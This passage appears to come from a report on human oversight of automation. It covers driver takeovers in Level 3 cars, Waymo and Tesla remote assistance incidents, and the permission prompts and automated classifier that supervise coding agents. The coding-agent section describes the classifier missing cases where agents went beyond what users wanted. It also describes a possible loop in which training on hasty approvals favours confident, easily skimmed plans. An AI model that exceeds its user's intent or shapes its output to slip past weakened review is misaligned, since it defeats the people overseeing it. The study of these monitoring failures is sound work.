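Because drivers differ so much, Liang and colleagues propose time budgets that adapt to the person and the situation. The car would predict the takeover time from the driver's posture, gaze and activity, as well as the traffic, then add a buffer. The car can use this prediction only if it knows early enough that the driver will have to take over. Before a motorway exit, it could easily ask a driver who is using a phone earlier than one who is watching the road, but it can't ask earlier when lane markings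 disappear without warning.

### Whether a long budget makes drivers less alert

More warning can help drivers take over, but a request made a minute in advance may come before they can see any reason for it. They may then treat it as a false alarm or return to what they were doing. Liang and colleagues describe the relation between warning time and results as an inverted U, in which results improve as the warning time grows past the predicted takeover time and get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long.

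The evidence for the second half of that curve is thin. Liang and colleagues themselves call the relation qualitative. They attribute the point about false alarms to Huang and Pitts, but that experiment tested budgets of only four and seven seconds. Wan and Wu tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and considered ten seconds acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover. This suggests that very long budgets bring little further benefit, but it doesn't show that they do harm. In one study, elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

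How much warning is too much also depends on speed. In one experiment, seven seconds was suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but excessive at 80 km/h, probably because the reason for the request was still easy to deal with.

The objection is strongest for a single urgent signal that sounds long before anything happens. Under the refinery guidance, this would not count as an alarm, since the driver has nothing to do yet. A quiet notice that the exit is two minutes away, followed by the formal request, would avoid the problem. The driver could use the time to finish a paragraph or end a call. Iqbal and Bailey's experiments found that interruptions at breakpoints like these were less disruptive.

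### Which warnings work best

The clearest result is that drivers take over sooner when a warning uses sound or vibration than when it is only visual. Zhang and colleagues put the difference at 1.41 seconds, based on the few studies that compared them directly. A driver looking down at a book can miss a light but will probably hear a chime.

Combining signals helps a little more. In a 2019 experiment by Yoon and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues tabulate, people watching a video took over in 2.42 seconds after a visual signal, 2.23 after a sound and 2.18 after a vibration. With the visual signal and the sound together, they took 1.97 seconds, and adding vibration reduced this only to 1.95. These differences are small compared with the variation between people, whose standard deviation was around one second in every condition. The UN regulation requires a visual signal with a sound or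 vibration from the start, which is consistent with this evidence. A more elaborate signal is unlikely to save much more time.

Head-up displays, which project information onto the driver's view of the road, may help drivers decide what to do but not respond sooner. In 2019, Eriksson and colleagues tested 25 people in a simulator with overlays that represented different stages of the four-stage model of automation. One overlay highlighted the important vehicle, another coloured the road to show whether the next lane was free, and a third used an arrow to show the driver what to do. None made drivers react significantly faster, but with the coloured road or the arrow, more drivers chose correctly between braking and changing lanes. An arrow can also encourage automation bias, because a driver who has just looked up has little chance to check it, and the car requests a takeover because it has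 reached its limits.

Designers can also use a countdown. In the experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took over after 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. Most did not wait until the end. The experiment had no comparison group with the same 60 seconds and no countdown, so the timing may reflect the display, the long time budget, or both.

Some evidence supports staged warnings. When van der Heiden and colleagues (2017) played a soft alert about 20 seconds before the handover, drivers looked at the road more and were more likely to put aside their other task before they had to drive. The evidence for explaining the cause of a takeover request is weaker. In a 2018 experiment by Moritz Körber and colleagues, drivers who received an explanation after each takeover felt they understood the system better but did not trust it more. An explanation given afterwards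 also can't help with the takeover itself. The messages on Air France 447 suggest that a cause is most useful when it is shown with the action it calls for, such as "Lane closed ahead, move left" in a car.

Weaver and DeLucia's meta-analysis found that giving drivers more information during the takeover had no overall effect on performance, which is a reason for caution about all of these additions. The designs may have varied so much that good and bad ones cancelled out. But a driver with ten seconds to look at the road also has little time to read extra information.

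### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies in the 2019 meta-analysis took place in real cars. A simulator lets researchers repeat the same dangerous event safely, but participants know they cannot be hurt and that something will happen within the hour. They are usually awake and sober, and have not spent months learning to trust the car. Zhang and colleagues could not examine drowsiness or the length of the automated drive because many papers did not report them.

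Takeover times from real roads look shorter. Liang and colleagues calculate a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. This mean is probably a poor guide to how quickly Level 3 owners would respond, since companies testing prototypes generally employ trained drivers to watch the road. Eriksson, Victoria Banks and Stanton made a closer comparison in 2017, with 26 drivers in a simulator and 12 in a Tesla on a public motorway. The drivers on the road generally resumed control faster, but the times in the two settings were strongly correlated.

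That result supports using simulators to compare designs, but it gives less support to using simulator takeover times directly as a safety limit. The drivers in the Tesla also had to supervise it, so none of them was watching a film when the takeover request came.

### Why carmakers dropped Level 3

The two German carmakers that had brought Level 3 to market withdrew it in 2026. electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026) reported the pause of Drive Pilot in January, and the revised S-Class arrived in the United States without it. BMW sold its equivalent, Personal Pilot L3, from 2024 to mid-2026, according to Auto.cz. Stellantis, the owner of Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep, had already shelved its system in 2025. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) notes that carmakers from China to North America still say they intend to pursue Level 3.

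Most of the reasons were commercial. WHO 13's *BMW offers Level 3 automated driver-assist system in 7-Series* reported before the launch that the system would add 6,000 euros to the price of the car. It let drivers look away from the road in slow traffic on approved German motorways, at up to 60 km/h. S&P Global adds that the systems regularly switched themselves off, which disappointed customers. Each time, a driver who was reading had to stop and take over, so the feature freed less of the driver's time than intended.

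Liability also played a part, because a manufacturer may be held responsible for what the car does while Level 3 is active. FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* puts the cost of developing a Level 3 system at up to $1.5 billion, about twice that of Level 2. It also describes the handover as a major technical obstacle. The car has to detect that it is about to reach its limit, then keep driving safely for several more seconds in the conditions that caused the problem. The backup equipment this requires helped make the cars expensive.

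Mercedes is replacing Drive Pilot with a more capable Level 2 system. Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that the new system allows hands-free driving at up to 85 mph on certain motorways, and that selected Californian owners will get it first, in December 2026. It works in far more places than Drive Pilot did, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. Mercedes has avoided the takeover request but brought back the problem of sustained attention, at higher speeds than Drive Pilot allowed.

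Mercedes has given different accounts of what will follow. Its representatives told WardsAuto that it was developing a new Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, says in Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* that the company intends to skip Level 3 and go to Level 4. A Level 4 car would never depend on a passenger to take over in ten seconds, but Burzer does not expect a production Mercedes to have Level 4 until after 2030.

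## Robotaxis that put questions to remote staff: Waymo

Even a Level 4 car encounters situations its software cannot interpret. Cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, can then send questions to staff who may be thousands of miles away. The industry calls this remote assistance, which means that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice without driving it.

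A Waymo car starts the exchange by sending a question to a remote agent. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of roadworks with an unusual arrangement of cones, where the car asks which lane the cones close. The agent looks at live pictures from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D model of what the car has detected, rewinds the video if necessary, and answers. Agents can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path for it.

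The car does not have to wait for the advice or follow it. According to Waymo's February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, the car keeps making its own decisions in the meantime and resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. In one of Waymo's videos, an agent suggests a path, but the car delays taking it because a cyclist is about to cross it.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time that February for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. The median one-way network delay was 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The network accounts for little of the wait for an answer, because the agent takes seconds to look at the scene and decide.

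Waymo's agents take requests from a shared pool, and each exchange typically lasts only seconds. Waymo doesn't expect them to watch 43 cars at once, which nobody could do. This spares them the task that Tesla's drivers find so hard, watching for a rare failure. But an agent joins each scene without having seen what led up to it, and has to rewind the video to find out.

### The San Francisco blackout

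On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but they sometimes send an agent a request for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for answers then added to the congestion.

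The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars coped well at first, according to Waymo's Chinmay Jain, but that their requests overloaded the staff as the outage continued into the evening.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, summarised the effects after a public hearing in March 2026. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. (Two months later Waymo had only about 3,000 cars in all its cities, so the count may include some cars more than once.) At least 63 times, somebody had to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

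Emergency workers also had to wait to reach Waymo. San Francisco's dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo had told the state regulator in January that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). A 40-minute delay to an ambulance is serious for a city even if stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles only three times.

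Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars stopped and requested help as Waymo had designed them to, but the rule for when to request it is also part of the design. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution when its service was small and that they worked in smaller outages.

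### How the queue grows

In an invented example, ten agents each take one minute to answer a question, so together they can answer ten a minute. If Waymo cars reach dark junctions 24 times a minute and each arrival prompts a question, the backlog grows by 14 questions a minute.

| Share of crossings where the car asks | Questions per minute | Cars waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for a car that asks at that point |
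|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 50% | 12 | 60 | 6 minutes |
| 60% | 14.4 | 132 | 13 minutes |
| 100% | 24 | 420 | 42 minutes |

At 60%, 4.4 more questions arrive each minute than the agents can answer. After half an hour the backlog is 30 × 4.4 = 132 questions, which ten agents need about 13 minutes to clear. The queue keeps growing whenever cars send questions at more than about 42% of crossings. Above that rate, a small increase in questions can lengthen the wait considerably. For example, going from 50% to 60% raises the number of questions by a fifth but more than doubles the wait.

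At 5%, the agents are busy only 12% of the time. If each car's questions arose independently of the others', more than ten would arrive in the same minute about once in 30 years. But a single event can make every car uncertain about the same thing at once, much as one upset at a refinery sets off hundreds of alarms, so these figures don't show that the team is too large. Staffing for an average evening gives no protection against such an event.

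A one-minute confirmation may be worthwhile for one car on a quiet night, but in an overloaded system it also delays every car further back in the queue, and LookOut's rule would not account for that delay. Waymo's cars settle most questions before an agent answers, but this would help less than usual because a dark traffic signal would still be dark a minute later.

The example leaves out the effect of stopped cars on traffic. They send no new requests, which slows the growth of the queue, but they also get in the way. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. Answering a request from the fourth car in a line doesn't get it moving while the first is still waiting. Smith speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning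 requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of agents alone.

### Fewer questions or more staff

Waymo's main remedy is to send its cars information about power outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. In effect, one message to the whole fleet replaces thousands of questions to remote staff. The company told the hearing that it had also adjusted the driving software, given its hotline staff more training and created a system for deciding which problems to deal with first.

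KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Jain told the city's supervisors that Waymo can also put more agents on duty at short notice, and that the agents' location had made no difference during the blackout. In the example, doubling the team to 20 after half an hour would clear the backlog in about 24 minutes. If the cars instead went back to asking at 5% of crossings, the original ten agents would clear it in 15 minutes, and Waymo wouldn't have to find ten more trained people on a Saturday night.

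However, this removes a check at junctions where other drivers are also confused. Waymo has not published how often an agent's answer changed what a car did, so outsiders can't tell how much safety the confirmations added. At the hearing, the company also declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had for the cars in operation, or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

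Another way to limit the damage is to change what a car does while it waits. Smith argues that a system belongs at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop, but is arguably only Level 3 if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane, as a human driver would not. He has a point, since a Level 4 system is supposed to cope with its own failures, but Level 3 is also a poor fit because a Waymo agent cannot take the wheel as a Level 3 driver can. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, says that an unanswered request must not affect safety, and that the lorry would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. A city street may have nowhere to pull over, especially when other robotaxis have already stopped there.

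### The school bus in Austin

Remote staff answered too late in San Francisco, and in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, they gave a car a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the Austin incident.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from its side, were extended. Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus with these signals on to stop and remain stopped. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it.

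A Waymo robotaxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The preliminary account does not explain what the agent saw or for how long. Waymo's general description suggests that the agent had live video and could rewind it. Flashing lights are dark part of the time, and passing cars can block a camera's view, but nobody outside the investigation knows whether either mattered here.

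The question's wording had two weaknesses, regardless of what the agent's screen showed. It combined two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. It also left out the most important fact, that the car had stopped for the bus and might drive on if the answer was "No". An agent asked "Can I pass this stopped school bus?" would at least have known what depended on the reply.

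The two possible mistakes were also very unequal, because a wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting a little longer, while a wrong "No" sent it past children who were boarding a bus. By the logic of LookOut's threshold, a car in this position should need much stronger evidence to leave than to stay.

One person's answer may not be strong enough. Suppose the car's software puts the probability that the signals are active at 90%, and agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. If the agent says "No", the probability that the signals are active is

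0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%

Even with a very reliable agent, a car that drives on after every "No" would pass an active bus about one time in three. These numbers are invented, and the NTSB has not reported the car's confidence level or how its software used the reply. But the example may be a reason for the car to stay where it is and ask a second agent when the answer contradicts its own reading and a mistake could kill someone.

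Waymo says its agents only advise, so by its account the car made the decision. But the car had stopped and sent the agent a question, and it drove on after the answer, so the answer probably determined what the car did. The agent may not have known there was a decision to make.

The car's ability to reject advice is a weaker safeguard when remote staff are answering a factual question than in Waymo's example of the cyclist. In that example, the car could check the suggested path against what its sensors detected. The software sends a factual question when it can't confidently identify what its sensors have detected, so it has much less to check the answer against.

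### A recall for a different fault

Waymo had already recalled its software because its cars were passing school buses, but the cause was different. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, explains that the cars are designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. After an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, a car that had stopped for a school bus could drive on because its software treated it as blocking the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this and no collisions. It sent a correction to all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

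The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at school times. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it had done so or planned to, and whether it would file a recall.

The incident on East Oltorf Street happened almost two months after Waymo finished installing the fix. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a fix has worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents occurred after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency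 also wants to find out what caused these later incidents.

The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. None of these accounts gives the number of later incidents that involved a remote agent. If several did, Waymo would need to change how the cars put questions to agents and use the answers, as well as how they recognise a school bus.

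### Tesla's remote drivers

Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. A specially trained agent could prompt a car stopped on a fast road to move at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, from a traffic lane onto the shoulder. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training.

Tesla goes further by letting its remote staff drive a robotaxi directly as a last resort, according to its March 2026 letter to Markey. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software limits them to 10 mph. The purpose is to move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to fetch it.

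Tesla's remote drivers have had at least two collisions, both in Austin. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes them using data that NHTSA had previously published only in redacted form. In July 2025, the safety monitor in a car asked for help. A remote operator took over, increased the speed, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, a remote operator hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Neither car had passengers. These two collisions are of little use for estimating the risk, because Tesla has not disclosed how often its staff drive cars remotely.

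Network delay matters much more to a remote driver than to someone who answers questions. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. If the video arrives that late, a fence ahead is already 1.3 metres closer than it looks, and the command to brake still has to reach the car.

Remote driving might have avoided some of the 63 manual retrievals in San Francisco. But driving a car out of a junction probably takes longer than answering a question, so it would also have kept agents busy while the queue was growing. Remote driving does make responsibility easier to trace, since the person who drove into the barricade was in control of the car, whereas in Austin the decision was split between the software and an agent who saw a single question.

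### What the companies disclosed

Senator Edward J. Markey's office wrote to seven companies in February 2026 and summarised their answers in a report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The table draws on the report and the letters.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Advise | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
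| Motional | Advise | Nevada | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Advise | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, or drive at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Advise, or move a stopped car at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
| Zoox | Advise | United States | At worst 333 ms |

The report found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Only Waymo uses staff overseas. Those staff hold local driving licences, so Waymo is also the only company where a substantial share of the staff lack a US one. Delays vary between companies, and no federal standard limits them. Every company claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the report cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt this.

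The Austin case undermines that last claim, at least for answers to factual questions. The report's concern about delay is more convincing for Tesla than for Waymo. Sending a question to the Philippines instead of Michigan adds a tenth of a second each way, while a car in the hypothetical queue waits 13 minutes. Other questions in the report are whether the agent in the Austin case had a US licence or saw outdated pictures. That agent worked in Michigan, and the bus was stationary, so a short delay would have changed little.

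Licences are a fair concern in general, because an agent who advises on a lane or a path needs to know the local rules. Fatigue may matter as much. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's staff take ten minutes off after every 75 minutes they work. Neither company published evidence on how shift length affects the quality of staff's answers.

The companies gave different reasons for withholding the number of interventions. May Mobility said that such figures aren't standardised and could mislead. Waymo said that the number of requests is not material, since its cars resolve most of them on their own. Motional gave a partial answer, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. Those percentages don't show whether the total number of remote interactions fell.

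The number of requests determines how long the queue gets, which mattered to San Francisco's ambulance crews whether or not each question was necessary. Waymo is right that a request doesn't prove that the car needed help, but it could address this by also publishing the share of requests that agents answer and the share of answers that change the car's plan.

Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the car and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe in combination. Waymo has a strong claim to meeting that test. It reports that in 127 million miles driven with remote staff available, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. The comparison is Waymo's own, and it leaves out harm caused without a crash, such as when a car blocks an ambulance.

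Markey is preparing legislation and has asked NHTSA to investigate how the industry uses remote staff, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

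## Coding agents that ask for permission

Unlike Waymo's remote staff, who answer questions about streets they have only just seen, developers who use coding agents answer questions about their own projects, usually while doing something else. A coding agent is a program built on a large language model that carries out a programming task in many steps. It reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands on the developer's computer, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31% of developers used such agents in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

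Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix an online shop that shows some order dates a day late. The agent can consult the developer at four points.

| Point | What the agent shows | What the developer can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "Which time zone should the shop use?" | What the task is |
| Plan approval | A proposal to correct how the site displays dates, then convert the 40,000 dates already stored | How to do it |
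| Command approval | The command that converts the stored dates | Whether this step happens |
| Review of finished work | The changed code | Whether to keep the code |

If a coding agent runs a command that damages stored dates while converting them, a careful review of the changed code will miss the damage because it does not appear there. Requiring a person to approve each command is meant to catch such commands before they run.

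Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before every file edit and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users could also turn the prompts off. Anthropic later added auto mode, in which software decides whether an action may go ahead. OpenAI's Codex has a similar range of settings, including an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of five commercial agents, which found that users commonly have to choose between approving a burdensome number of actions themselves and leaving the decision to a language model, with little insight into how it decides.

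### Approving plans and approving commands

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading. That may be right, but the figure alone isn't enough to establish it. If one command in 100 deserved rejection, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99%. The rejection rate for plans also reflects more than attention, because a developer may reject a sound plan in favor of another approach, while few people have preferences about a command that lists files.

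Plans are still easier to judge than individual commands. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, and the developer sees it before the work starts, with the goal still in mind. A request to approve a command usually shows a single line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, identifies this as the form that tells the user least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in `setup.py`, and the prompt does not show that code.

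Developers who review code carefully often approve a coding agent's actions with less care. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Respondents who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the rest, perhaps because they use agents more and so both hear about more incidents and see more prompts. The data are self-reported and the sample is not representative, but respondents had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

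*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reported that only three of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button to make them go away. Anthropic's data show that by June 2026, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks in at least one session or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. For many users, the realistic alternative to automated review is therefore no review.

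These habits are usually called approval fatigue, the counterpart of alarm fatigue in hospitals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 problem reports and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt had not told the user enough. Better wording could help with the uninformative prompts, but not where users had already switched prompts off.

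### One dangerous command among the routine ones

To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check.

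The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the check blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having the testers review every command as well would have added little, because they caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed.

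Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random, and people who clicked quickly may have reached their fiftieth prompt more often than people who read each one. Fatigue explains only part of the result, since testers approved most of the dangerous commands even at the start. Some may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their own work, and others may not have understood the command or may not have cared about a project that wasn't theirs.

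That last possibility is the study's main weakness. A developer at work has files to lose and knows which of them matter. But the testers knew they were being watched, which usually makes people more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment cannot show whether a few people catch most dangers or everyone catches a few. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. Someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%, so a fair comparison needs to count both missed dangers and false alarms.

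Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the agent and reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for the study's faults to reverse the result where users click through prompts by habit. The study provides much less evidence about developers who read the commands and know the project.

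The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. All came from accounts whose owners had consented to the use of their data. A language model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

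These percentages cover only flagged sessions, which can distort the comparison. In an invented example, each mode has 100,000 sessions, and the software flags 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto sessions. If 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto sessions contain serious harm, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, as Anthropic reports, even though more auto sessions contain serious harm. Anthropic does not publish the number of flagged sessions or the total number of sessions for each mode. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their projects and habits. The experiment with testers is much stronger evidence.

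The closest independent comparison is an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. As Salerno and colleagues summarise it, some participants approved each action, some relied on automated review, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The written rules blocked less overreach than either other method. A person explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far at the time they occurred, which supports Anthropic's diagnosis but doesn't establish how well Anthropic's own check works.

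### Automated review by default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and small-team plans. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions without a user at the keyboard, and those using a special configuration for American health data, still started with manual approval.

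According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files without approval. It can also edit files inside the project, because developers normally keep earlier versions and can undo a bad change. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow each one. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a wrong decision.

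The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter blocks anything doubtful, and a slower stage reconsiders only what the filter blocked. In tests of an early version on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases where the agent had gone further than the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true share missed by the two stages together could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

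In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request without meaning to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows what they meant, which gives human review an advantage over the classifier, provided that the user reads the permission prompt.

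BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports second-hand that an earlier version of the check let most dangerous actions through in a test built from ambiguous requests. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

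Switching modes can cause a form of mode confusion. Many users have written rules that let broad classes of commands, such as any Python code, run without a prompt. Auto mode suspends these rules because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier, but the rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. A developer who leaves auto mode to be more careful can therefore end up with no check on the commands these rules cover.

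### What the user knows when the prompts return

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. A mistaken block therefore usually makes the agent retry without interrupting the user, so the check can be wrong much more often than a sepsis alert without tiring people. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the check misses 17% of those. Out of 100,000 actions, it would block 83 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. Only about one block in six would be correct, but the user might not notice any of the blocks.

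After its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the session. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, three blocks in a row would almost never happen by chance, so they probably mean that the agent is stuck on one obstacle or that the classifier keeps misclassifying one legitimate task. Twenty blocks can accumulate by chance in a long session, since at the same rate an agent that did nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 5,000 actions.

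The return to manual approval is a handover, and the user may be poorly prepared for it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. The user may have been in a meeting while the agent tried several approaches and changed a dozen files before it got stuck. The user must then decide whether to approve an action that is more likely than usual to be a bad one, because the prompt appears only after several rejections by the automated check.

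Unlike a driver or an airline pilot, the developer has time to read the session's history before deciding, because the agent waits for an answer. But a long record of commands is tedious to read, and a person who wants the task finished can approve the next command with a single keystroke. Neither of Anthropic's articles on the check describes a summary for the user at this point. A useful summary would give the original request, the blocked actions with the reasons, the changes the agent has already made and the remaining options. For a session that reached 20 blocks over several hours, it would also have to show which blocks are related.

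### Whether supervising agents wears people down

A better summary would help with one handover, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents gradually destroys the abilities that supervision needs. Users have to pursue their own goals, follow a long, fast stream of actions, and judge each request as an expert would. They cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose practice and become worse at noticing mistakes. This extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who use AI agents.

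Mitchell and colleagues describe a further risk, one that process plants did not have. Developers of AI systems often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and use it to train or evaluate the next version. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training can favour plans and summaries like these, which then get even less scrutiny. The steps are plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened in a coding agent.

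They propose changes to both the interface and the workplace.

| Aim | In the interface | In the workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Make people think before they approve | Ask users to record their own view before they see the agent's; ask what assumption an approval rests on | Teach people which errors to expect and how to notice their own fatigue |
| Save attention for important decisions | Set clear limits on what the agent may do alone; group related changes for review; check routine properties automatically | Enforce breaks, rotate tasks and share long sessions between people |
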